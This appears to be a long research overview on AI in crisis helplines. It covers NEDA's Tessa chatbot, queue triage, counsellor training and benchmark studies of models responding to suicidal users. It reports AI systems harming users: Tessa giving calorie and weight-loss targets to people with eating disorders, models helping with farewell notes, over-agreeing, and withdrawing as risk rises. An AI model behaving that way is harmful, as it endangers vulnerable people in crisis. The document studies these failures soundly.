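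Whoever is right about the contract, the trial had tested a different product. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warn that results for a scripted chatbot may not apply to one that uses AI, and that an AI chatbot's results may not apply after it is upgraded. They add that Tessa was never purely scripted, because it already used an algorithm to classify comments as positive or negative.

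In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa after hearing that NEDA was promoting it. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa's answer included tips on healthy eating, and when she asked for details, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. This advice can make an eating disorder worse, though most people would find it ordinary dieting advice.

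Maxwell described the conversation on social media. By her account, reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA officials publicly called her claims a lie, then deleted the post after she sent them screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar answers from Tessa and published them too. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots and two days before the planned transition.

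Thompson defended Tessa's record, saying that 5,289 people had used it without NEDA seeing anything similar, that traffic had risen by 600% the week before as people tried to trick it, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off-message. That is about 25 messages, but each user receives many. In the researchers' study, Tessa sent about 44 per user. If 0.1% of messages were bad and the errors fell at random, about 4% of users would see at least one. The real share was probably lower, since bad messages tend to come in the same conversation, but the rate per message still understates the problem for users. Maxwell did not have to trick Tessa either, as she opened with a question that any visitor might ask.

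NEDA had also received earlier warnings. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. NEDA passed them on, and Cass quickly removed the text. Rauws said the text was part of Tessa's script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it.

Rauws said NEDA complained again in early 2023, this time about an answer from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a bad answer from a feature that the chief executive said NEDA had never been told about.

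### Which checks were missing

Maxwell would probably have received the same dieting advice from Tessa even if NEDA had kept every member of staff. Tessa had run alongside the helpline for more than a year, and no volunteer took part in Tessa's conversations.

The closure removed other protections. Before it, a volunteer could respond to a child who mentioned suicide while asking about food, and paid staff and supervisors supported the volunteers. Users whom Tessa had confused or upset could also turn to the helpline. Fischetti tried Tessa after learning of the closure and got links unrelated to her questions. She worried that people would leave NEDA's site feeling that nobody was there for them.

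Nobody had ever followed Tessa's conversations live, and its introduction told users so during the study. NEDA and Cass had no shared understanding of who had to approve changes to the software, and there is no public evidence that anyone repeated the researchers' tests after the upgrade. It is also unclear whether anyone kept reading transcripts every month once Tessa was on NEDA's site. Monthly reading might have revealed the generative answers well before May 2023.

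Complaints did work as a check, but Cass appears to have treated each one as a fault in a single answer. That is reasonable for a chatbot with a fixed script, because deleting a bad line removes it for everyone. When the software composes its own answers, the same bad advice can come back in different words, so one complaint is a reason to test many other answers. Sharp and colleagues ask whether the same underlying AI was also supporting other health services, whose users would then have been at risk.

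Maxwell and Conason were well placed to find the problem because both knew a lot about eating disorders. But someone who is ill and wants permission to eat less may welcome the same advice and have no reason to report it.

### AI that talks to people in the queue

More recent projects keep the counsellors and use AI while people wait for them. Whakarongorau Aotearoa, which runs New Zealand's 1737 helpline, planned to launch an AI system called Welcome in May 2026. It was meant for people who text 1737 or use the web chat of Women's Refuge, a domestic violence service. In July, the organisation's *Funding boost welcomed as complexity of mental health calls continues to rise* (2026) listed Welcome among its new initiatives, along with government money for more counsellors.

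Microsoft's *Whakarongorau Aotearoa / New Zealand Telehealth Services launches AI welcome service* describes Welcome, which tells people at the start that they are talking to AI. It asks for their contact details and why they got in touch, checks how they are doing and reflects back what they have said. If they agree, it can suggest breathing techniques, but it may not give clinical guidance or medical advice. The counsellor who joins can see what the person has already explained. Anyone who doesn't want to talk to AI can wait in silence, according to RNZ's *AI tool to assist with telehealth mental health calls*.

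Whakarongorau's Welcome service is much more limited than what NEDA planned, and it keeps the most important human check, because everyone who stays in the queue reaches a counsellor. McBeth reports in *Whakarongorau builds AI-powered Welcome service* that the organisation developed it with clinical oversight and tested it with staff, partner services and people with lived experience.

Neither Microsoft nor McBeth says whether anyone reads the exchange live, or what happens if someone reveals in the first minute that they are in immediate danger. The hardest case is a person who reveals this and then leaves. They might have left without telling anyone if Welcome had not been there, but now the service holds information that could justify urgent action, and a counsellor may not see it in time.

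Welcome has no published evaluation yet. Anna Campbell, who is responsible for support services at Whakarongorau, told McBeth that success would be about connection and experience rather than efficiency. That aim is humane but difficult to measure. The service could start by comparing how many people give up before a counsellor joins, with and without Welcome, and by asking counsellors how often the information Welcome collected was wrong.

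Reflecting callers' words back made no measurable difference when human counsellors did it, so we can't assume that the comforting part of the conversation helps. Louise Cowpertwait, a psychologist, told RNZ that just having something to do while waiting could be important for a person in distress, though she also urged caution.

Welcome can only slightly reduce the number of people who don't get through, because it doesn't answer phone calls or add counsellors. It may shorten text conversations by collecting background information in advance. If it saved 3 minutes of a 30-minute conversation, the same staff could take about 11% more conversations. But Whakarongorau's mental health contacts already take about 50% longer than they used to, so more complex cases could easily use up the time saved.

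According to Borneo Bulletin's *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030*, Seoul's city government also planned to add a chatbot and text messaging while increasing the staff of its 24-hour counselling line from 12 to 30 by 2026.

### AI that decides who goes first

Helplines can also use AI without having people talk to it, as Crisis Text Line does when it ranks its queue by risk. A wrong score changes how long someone waits, but not what the counsellor says to them.

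A made-up example shows whose wait gets shorter and whose gets longer. Suppose 100 people are waiting, 10 of them at high risk, and counsellors can start two conversations a minute. If people are answered in random order, the average wait is about 25 minutes. Suppose instead that software flags 8 of the 10 high-risk people and, by mistake, 9 of the other 90. The 17 people it flags go first and wait four and a half minutes on average. The other 83, including the two high-risk people the software missed, wait just under 30 minutes on average.

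In this example, ranking is worthwhile. Eight people in danger each wait about 20 minutes less, and the two people the software missed each wait about 4 or 5 minutes longer. Those two wait even longer if new texters keep arriving, because everyone the software flags goes ahead of them. On a busy night, they could wait for hours or give up.

The counsellor who eventually answers can discover that the score was too low only if the texter is still waiting. A service that checks its software only against completed conversations will therefore miss some of the software's worst errors. It also needs to read the messages of people who left the queue and, where possible, contact them.

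People can do some of this work instead. South Korea planned to set up a rapid response team in July 2026 to check whether callers on hold were in urgent situations. A person can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, but checking the queue leaves staff less time for counselling.

### Whether any crisis line runs without counsellors

There is no documented case of a crisis line that answers people with an AI agent and has no counsellors, though one may exist that nobody has described. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Crisis Line Sector*, write that the extent of AI use on crisis lines is unknown. They are reviewing the research and expect results by winter 2027.

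NEDA came close to replacing crisis support staff with a chatbot, but it did not consider its helpline a crisis line, and it withdrew the chatbot, Tessa, before the planned transition date. Other chatbots for eating disorders are still in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* covers the first six months of real-world use of JEM, which offers education and not crisis support. Sharp, who worked on an earlier version, and colleagues describe JEM as rule-based, with predetermined scripts and buttons. A chatbot of this kind can't invent dieting advice, but it also can't respond properly to a disclosure its designers didn't anticipate.

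The argument from unmet demand applies only partly to people who discuss suicide with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some have tried a helpline and failed to get through, but others might have called one if the chatbot had not been available.

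## Training counsellors and testing AI models before the first contact

A crisis line's first check is deciding who or what may answer, before anyone gets in touch. Counsellors qualify through training, role-play and supervised practice. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is testing before release, and the strongest models of 2026 score well on much of it. But a good score applies only to the version tested, in the situations that the testers thought to include. NEDA's chatbot went wrong after its hosting company changed the software that researchers had tested.

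### How counsellors qualify

The 988 network checks centres as well as counsellors. A centre must be accredited by an outside body, such as the American Association of Suicidology. If an area badly needs a centre, an unaccredited one can join provisionally and has a year to become accredited. According to 988 Lifeline, joining takes about six to eight months. Everyone who answers contacts, or who trains or supervises those who do, must pass the network's required training before handling a conversation independently. A centre may not let an untrained receptionist sort incoming contacts.

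Centres also set their own training protocols, which vary widely. CrisisCrowd's *Study Report*, a 2023 survey of 988 counsellors, notes that centres may hire people without educational prerequisites, so training on the job is often their only preparation. Some trainees hear dozens of real calls or chats and do extensive role-play, while others finish in two weeks or less without hearing a real contact. Because the survey was informal, it can't show how common each kind of training is.

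According to *The Impact of Caller Gender on Telephone Crisis-Helpline Workers’ Interpretation of Suicidality*, trainees at an Australian national helpline spend at least 67 hours in class over three months. Two trainers usually lecture on a subject such as grief or suicide, and the trainees then practise it in role-plays. In a role-play, the trainer can become evasive or angry to see how the trainee copes, without a mistake harming anyone. Trainees start taking calls only after this training, at first on supervised shifts.

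### What suicide-intervention training changed

The best evidence on whether training changes counsellors' behaviour is a randomised trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a widely used two-day workshop. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) assigned 17 centres in the national US network to receive the training in one of three periods, using the centres still waiting as a comparison. Two staff members from each centre spent five days learning to teach the workshop and then taught it to their colleagues. Observers monitored 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people without knowing which counsellors had taken the workshop.

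*ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that callers whose counsellor had taken the ASIST workshop seemed significantly more hopeful at the end of the call than other callers, and less overwhelmed, depressed or suicidal. The trained counsellors kept callers on the phone longer and talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who could help.

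However, counsellors who attended the workshop were no more likely than others to ask about past attempts or current plans, and no better at showing empathy or building rapport. Both groups too often left out the risk assessment. The workshop improved calls but did not correct the omission that observers had noted most often on the national line.

Uneven teaching may be part of the reason. Researchers who analysed videos of the workshops at these centres rated the trainers as solidly capable in only 18% of their observations. Counsellors whose trainer had been more skilful in teaching the segment on asking about suicide were more likely to ask callers about earlier suicidal thoughts and current plans. Most of these counsellors were already working on the lines, so the trial is weaker evidence of what the workshop does for beginners.

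AI does not share this weakness, because a change to a model affects conversations without passing through trainers of uneven skill, but this also means that a change for the worse spreads as fast as an improvement.

### How researchers test a model

The simplest test is a single-message vignette. Researchers send the model one message, perhaps from someone who hints at wanting to die, and grade the reply. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can't show whether the model would ask a good follow-up question after an evasive answer.

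Testing with a simulated caller is closer to role-play. A second language model plays a distressed person over several turns, following instructions about what to reveal and when. Alternatively, researchers write the person's messages in advance and the model being tested replies to each one. This makes models easier to compare, but the person never reacts to what the model has said.

Clinicians can also rate finished transcripts. GeekWire reports that trained clinicians scored every reply in a test by Mpathic, a company that works with leading AI developers. Few groups can afford this for tens of thousands of replies, so most have clinicians rate a sample, check that an AI judge gives similar ratings, and use the AI judge to rate the rest.

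Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, a test from the company Scale AI, show how such a judge works. Each of their 718 conversations comes with about ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply names a suitable crisis service. An AI model drafted most of the lists, and clinicians then rewrote them and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three AI judges read the reply, and the majority decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

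score = Σ(weight × met) / Σ(weight), where "met" is 1 or 0.

Suppose a conversation is scored on four criteria: recognising the crisis (20 points), naming a crisis service (15), showing compassion (15) and not moralising (10). A reply that does everything except name the service scores 45 out of 60, or 75%. That looks like a good score, even though the reply doesn't tell the person whom to call.

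The judges are about as reliable as the clinicians. Rein and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 between the judges' majority vote and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between pairs of clinicians. A majority vote of three reduces the effect of individual errors, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the judges know more than the clinicians.

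Clinicians disagree most about urgency. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 transcripts. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, and most disagreements were between "high" and "imminent". A test can't hold a model to a standard of urgency that clinicians don't share, and trainers who grade role-plays have the same difficulty.

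### Replies to a single message

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,046 test messages from public mental health datasets and sent each one to five models three times. An AI judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 very rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so markedly more often. All five responded poorly to indirect or ambiguous signs of risk.

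GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, matched human experts better than two other models did at sorting messages by type of crisis. A model can be good at labelling a crisis and still respond to it badly, so a service that wants to use one model as both its AI agent and its monitor model needs to test the two jobs separately.

Chatbots sold for mental health have not done better than general ones. In an August 2025 study described by Scienceline (2026), researchers rated 29 public chatbots, 24 of them mental health products, as adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how they intervened when a user was suicidal. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review on an app maker's website, reports that none met the full standard.

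*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared six general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with six models specialised for mental health. The specialised models conversed reasonably well but were markedly weak where risk was involved, and none of the twelve did well on everything. The study took its crisis categories and its way of rating replies from *Between Help and Harm*, so the two results are not wholly independent, and a flaw in that method would affect both.

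A counsellor's response should also become stronger as the danger increases. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models with 840 messages about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, using four levels of severity for each symptom and five wordings for each level. The models recommended professional help much more often for a mild symptom than for none. As symptoms became more severe, some models recommended it more often, but others hardly changed. If a model recommends professional help to almost everyone who mentions a symptom, it will include most people in danger, but staff can't use its recommendations to identify them.

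Benson and colleagues also found that models referred people much less often when instructed to play a fictional character. That matters most for companion apps, where the product is a chatbot that plays a character. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports an October 2025 study in which companion chatbots did worse than general ones in conversations with simulated teenagers. The general chatbots, which included ChatGPT and Gemini, still failed to refer the teenager to appropriate help in about a quarter of conversations.

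### Simulated callers and the strongest models

Results from 2026 are much better. In September, Vowels and colleagues published scores for 33 models in 125 configurations (combinations of a model, its instructions and its reasoning setting). Each configuration talked with 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Most of the patients were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, 96.11, while the weakest configuration scored 52.39.

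Most of the difference between models came from risk exploration, which means finding out how serious and immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Scores for this ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 and averaged 79.9. It involves much the same questions that counsellors asked no more often after the ASIST workshop. The best models probably ask them more reliably than most of the counsellors whom observers have monitored, but nobody has yet scored both on the same form.

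There are reasons for caution about K-Bench. Kivira Health, which employs some of the co-authors, paid for part of the work. GPT-4o both played the patients and judged the replies, so the test may never include ways of hinting at suicide that GPT-4o can't recognise. To check that the patients were realistic, the researchers compared them with 50 conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda. But those conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show that the simulated suicidal patients talk the way suicidal people do.

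Transluce, a non-profit, tried to solve that problem by making its simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that it used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. In more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models, Transluce found that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. Yet most were still too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Often the same reply also urged the user to seek support, so a judge that only checks for a crisis line's number would pass it.

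Mpathic's clinicians tested six major AI models in 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns. They concluded in May 2026 that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

### Spotting a crisis without acting on it

In the October 2026 TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. DistressBench came out the same month and is very probably the research behind the article. It supports a milder version of that claim.

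Rein and colleagues tested 25 models and looked at the 36,337 replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these replies, the model missed at least one step that clinicians wanted it to take towards getting the person help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. In a random sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, 94.5% still contained some route to a human being, though 18% had none in the final reply. These figures suggest that about 6% of recognised crises ended in a reply with no route to human help, and that in about 2% the model never offered one.

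The table shows the share of criteria that models met, by weight. The best model is not the same in every row.

| What clinicians looked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
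| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The bottom row matters less than it seems, because the software that drafted the criteria put a disclaimer into every conversation, whether or not it was needed. De-escalation is the more serious weakness. Models also did no better when the person was closer to acting, averaging 70.0% for people who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for people who were already doing so.

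Many of the omissions seem to reflect the models' preferences more than their abilities. Rein and colleagues showed each model its own reply and one that met a criterion it had failed, and asked which was better to send. Of the weight the models had lost, 85% came from criteria they could apply correctly when told about them but did not favour when left to choose. About two-fifths of the models' explanations concerning routes to help were arguments for leaving that step out. Omitting it may sometimes be right, since a person who has just opened up can feel dismissed by a list of phone numbers. Developers may be able to change such a preference more easily than teach a missing skill.

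Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest total score, 88.4%, compared with a median of 71.4%. It also wrote the longest replies, typically 747 words compared with 320 for the median model. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and a simple adjustment for length moves Muse Spark from first place to seventh. Somebody in acute distress may not read 747 words, and no counsellor would send that much in one text. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the criteria in front of them. It is unknown how an ordinary counsellor would score.

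DistressBench also stops too early for a crisis line. It simulates people talking to a general-purpose chatbot, so a reply can earn full marks for signposting. A person who has already contacted a crisis line needs the AI agent to bring in a counsellor, ideally by warm transfer, and none of these tests measures whether it can.

### Long conversations

Short tests can overstate how well a model detects suicidal thoughts. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, into therapy transcripts at depths of up to 200 turns. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal statements, and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Models in every family got worse as the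 conversation grew longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns.

Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians on detection at 200 turns. But a model's score on short exchanges overstates how well it will perform later in a conversation, while a counsellor's score would not.

The content of the conversation affected performance more than its length did, and performance fell most when the earlier turns were adversarial. Repeating the model's instructions recovered about 89% of the lost performance in therapy transcripts, but only 38% in one adversarial condition. An operator could automate this at almost no cost. However, Kalinich and colleagues tested only whether models could classify a statement, and a model that detects the risk may still reply badly.

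In a small test of longer sessions by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 sessions of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, and pushed it into at least one violation in 18 of them. Most often it was too eager to agree with the user. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a test of nine models in which concerning behaviour also built up over several replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least of it and Grok 4 the most. Intervening early reduced the problem for the next five turns, which is a good reason to check conversations before they end.

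### How long a pass lasts

A certified counsellor is much the same person a month later, but a model may have changed, because its developer can replace it and the operator can rewrite its instructions. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model was told to act therapeutically. These instructions raised the risk score in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. The average change was close to zero, but the score rose by almost 18 points for one small IBM model and fell by about 6 for one Nvidia model. Asking models to reason for longer lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. A change that looks sensible can therefore make a model less safe, so a service should repeat its tests after every change, including those intended to improve safety.

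The software around the model needs testing too. In DistressBench, one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations that were escalating but only 0.8% of those in which someone was planning suicide, so whatever blocked the replies was responding to agitation more than to danger. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026) examined the crisis features of six AI mental health apps between December 2025 and January 2026. The apps scored between 13.0 and 40.3 out of 65, and several sent users to outside websites through broken or inaccessible links. The paper lists an affiliation with Elomia Health, another company in the field, which may be a conflict of interest, but anyone can check whether the links work.

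Testers can run far more simulated conversations with an AI agent than a trainee could complete. Suppose a trainee and an AI agent each badly mishandle one conversation in 1,000. Thirty role-plays with the trainee would have about a 3% chance of exposing the problem, while 3,000 simulated conversations with the AI agent would have about a 95% chance. A service could therefore know much more about an AI agent's rare failures than about a new volunteer's.

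That advantage covers only the situations in the test. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes an experiment with seven risk factors, which a person could disclose in 5,040 orders. The researchers tried five of these orders with the model OLMo and found that it could become more withdrawn as the person disclosed more. A trainer who saw a trainee withdraw in this way once would probably ask why and try other role-plays to see if it happened again. Repeating the same five orders thousands of times would not show how OLMo responds to the other 5,035.

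Developers can also train a model on a published test, much as a trainee might memorise the role-play scripts. Vowels and colleagues keep their scenarios secret for this reason, and Rein and colleagues withhold half of theirs.

AI agents have no equivalent of the outside body that accredits a 988 centre. Benson and colleagues note that researchers and clinicians have no widely accepted standard for how a general-purpose model should respond to distress. In November 2025, an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, discussed AI for mental health, and Moen lists the detection of suicidality among the topics. The committee can only advise the FDA, so its views do not set a pass mark. For now, a service that wants to use an AI agent has to choose the tests and set the pass mark itself, when it may already be short of staff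 and hoping the agent will pass.

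## What a counsellor notices during the conversation

During a contact, the counsellor is often the only person who could notice that something is wrong. Callers may hint at danger, deny it or go quiet, and the counsellor may realise halfway through that a standard question doesn't fit the person. A service that replaces counsellors with an AI agent needs to know how much counsellors notice this way and how much of it software can detect.

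### Signs that callers do not state

Many people in danger never say so plainly. For *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims*, Balt, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) interviewed the parents and friends of 35 Dutch people under 20 who had died by suicide. Fifteen of the 18 girls had told someone unambiguously about suicidal thoughts or plans, but only six of the 17 boys had been that clear in the years before their deaths. The boys more often asked general questions about death or made jokes that seemed random at the time.

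To find out which signs telephone workers associate with suicide risk, Hunt, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, surveyed 137 workers at an Australian crisis line, most of them volunteers. The workers rated 11 common warning signs from 1 (low risk) to 7 (high risk), once for male callers and once for female callers. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, and found three patterns:

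- mood, which included sleep problems, agitation and dramatic changes in mood
- hopelessness, which included feeling trapped and seeing no reason for living
- anger, which included a wish for revenge

Recklessness was part of the anger pattern only in men, and withdrawal and heavier drinking or drug use were part of the mood pattern only in women.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that workers may recognise these patterns without having been taught them. But the workers rated a written list, so the survey can't show what they notice on a real call. The differences between men and women could also lead to errors. The researchers knew of no evidence that male and female callers present different risks, and a worker who expects suicidal men to sound angry may overlook one who sounds tired.

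The survey did not follow any callers, so it can't show whether the signs predict anything. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar signs predicted suicide, using 269,374 clinicians' evaluations of US veterans. Suicidal thoughts, direct preparations for an attempt and anxiety all predicted suicide within 30 days. Hopelessness did not, once the researchers accounted for the other factors, and anger was associated with about half the risk. This doesn't show that anger is protective, because patients who seemed to be at high risk may have received more treatment. Veterans in clinics also differ from people who call a crisis line.

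Even a sign that is more common before suicide is weak evidence about what one person will do. Clinicians recorded hopelessness in 64,325 evaluations, and a suicide followed within 30 days in 48 of them, or about one in 1,340. Their overall judgement was not much better, as they had rated the immediate risk as low in 73 of the 144 evaluations that preceded a suicide within 30 days. These signs are good reasons to ask another question, but neither a counsellor nor an AI agent can use them to predict who will die.

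A change in one person may be more informative. The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts* summarises interviews with 349 people in hospital after an attempt. Researchers compared the six hours before the attempt with six hours on the previous day. Nine signs distinguished the two periods, including feeling hostile, empty or scared, and seeing no reason for living. The attempt may have affected how patients remembered those hours. A counsellor usually has no information about the previous day to compare with.

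Sudden calm is especially hard to interpret. The American Association of Suicidology's *Recognizing the Warning Signs* lists sudden relief after a period of despair, which can mean that the person has decided to die by suicide. In *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, relatives recalled that men had often seemed more relaxed shortly before their deaths, and had taken this for recovery. The study did not include relatives of men who relaxed and did recover, so it cannot show how often calm is a warning sign. Counsellors usually hope the person will become calm, but they can still ask what has changed.

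A counsellor's intuition may fail just before a suicide. *Suicide risk in schizophrenia* describes an older clinical view that the concern a suicidal person arouses in others disappears immediately beforehand. If that is right, always asking about unexplained calm would be safer than waiting to feel uneasy, and an AI agent could follow that rule.

### What the voice adds, and what text removes

Telephone counsellors can't see the caller, so they depend on tone, pauses and pace. Trained listeners agree only moderately about what they hear. In *Establishment and psychometric characteristics of emotional words list for suicidal risk assessment* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), seven researchers labelled the emotions in recordings from a Beijing hotline. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Callers who sounded despairing tended to score higher on a suicide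 risk scale. But of 11 emotions, only numbness was significantly more common among callers who later reported an attempt, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.049). If the 11 comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 43% of the time.

Software that uses only the voice has similar limits. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, trained a conventional machine-learning model on clips from a Chinese hotline. It distinguished high from low risk with 75% accuracy and missed 24% of the high-risk clips. With simpler measures such as pitch and loudness, the best model did no better than chance. The researchers also excluded calls with an unclear level of risk, which are the ones where a counsellor most needs help.

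Combining voice and words works better. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours of speech. Two experts had sorted the calls into no crisis (55), low crisis (42) and medium-to-high crisis (57). One AI model transcribed each call, and another added written notes about the voice, such as "trembling" or "sobbing". A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on other calls from the set, then classified each call's crisis level.

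The system matched the experts in 80.5% of calls, and its macro F1, which weights the three levels equally, was 0.802. Without the notes about the voice, accuracy fell to 76.4% and macro F1 to 0.761. The notes helped it match the experts on about six more of the 154 calls, a gain smaller than the usual variation between the five rounds of testing. It still got about 30 calls wrong. The system judged whole calls after they had ended, and it learned to agree with experts rather than to predict what happened to the callers. Chiba and colleagues present it as an aid to human staff.

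A human counsellor can't hear the person in a text conversation, so no vocal evidence is lost when an AI agent answers texts instead. Chiba and colleagues give the example of a caller who said they had to move out of a school dormitory. The words could be neutral, but the caller was sobbing. A counsellor who read the same words in a text would have to ask how the person felt, as an AI agent would. Both can notice a long gap before a reply, and software can time it exactly. On the phone, an AI agent that works only from a transcript may lose a lot of vocal evidence. An agent that analyses the voice can make other mistakes, since *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification* warns that background noise, poor equipment, tiredness and illness can all distort the measurements.

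### Asking again, and knowing the caller

A person who answers "no" when a counsellor asks about suicide may still be at risk. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a review of 22 studies in which about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied having them. Cambridge University Press' *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide* reports an analysis of 70 studies in which about 60% of people who died by suicide had denied such thoughts to a psychiatrist or GP, though some may have been telling the truth at the time.

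Asking again in different words can identify some people who at first deny suicidal thoughts. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. In follow-up questions, 46 of them (14%) said they had thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. This was a questionnaire about the past in a group where most people had answered yes, so the figure on a crisis line could be quite different.

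Staff sometimes judge the danger to be high despite what the person tells them. *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome* covers 710 psychiatric inpatients, 72 of whom had many symptoms of acute crisis. These 72 reported fewer suicidal thoughts than the others, yet staff more often rated their risk as high. The staff could see how agitated these patients were, whereas a counsellor on the phone can only hear agitation. The study doesn't establish that the staff were right.

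An operator can easily instruct an AI agent to ask a question a second time, but it is difficult to choose a moment when the question won't feel like an interrogation. In *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026), one person with a mental illness said that a therapist can "re-ask about things when it's appropriate" and that ChatGPT can't.

A counsellor who recognises a repeat caller can more easily notice change, and repeat calls are fairly common. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* covers 2,345 high-risk calls to a Chinese hotline, of which 345 came from people already in the group. A counsellor who knows a caller's voice may also learn more from it. In *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk*, the features that changed as a patient became more suicidal differed from those that distinguished suicidal patients from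 others, although with 60 features to test, a few would differ by chance.

Whether a counsellor recognises a returning caller depends heavily on luck. If a service has 50 counsellors and routes calls at random, someone who calls back has a 2% chance of reaching the same one. An AI agent could retrieve every earlier conversation at once, which would be an improvement over people, provided callers agree to it. Some of Purohit and Heuer's participants liked being remembered but wanted to choose what the software kept.

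### Doubting the script and telling a colleague

Counsellors can depart from a procedure that makes no sense for the person they are helping, which NEDA's scripted chatbot, Tessa, could not do. Today's language models are more flexible, but they can still follow an operator's instructions too rigidly or skip an important step.

A counsellor who is unsure can also say so and ask for help. A model that classifies risk can do something similar by reporting a probability with its answer, so that the service can send borderline cases to a person. This works only when the probability reflects how likely the answer is to be right. A model that has never learned that a phrase can hint at risk may assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

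After a difficult contact, a counsellor may tell a colleague that it felt wrong even though they followed every rule. It is hard to know how often this happens, because observers who monitor calls don't hear break-room conversations. An AI agent leaves a complete transcript, but nobody will raise a troubling contact with a colleague unless the operator has built a way to identify it.

Counsellors don't always take their doubts to colleagues either. For *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line. Some had asked ChatGPT how to respond to a type of crisis, and one had breached privacy by pasting parts of real conversations into it. When volunteers take their doubts to ChatGPT, a supervisor may never learn of them. If many volunteers take advice from the same model, their mistakes will also become more alike.

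### Fifty counsellors and one model

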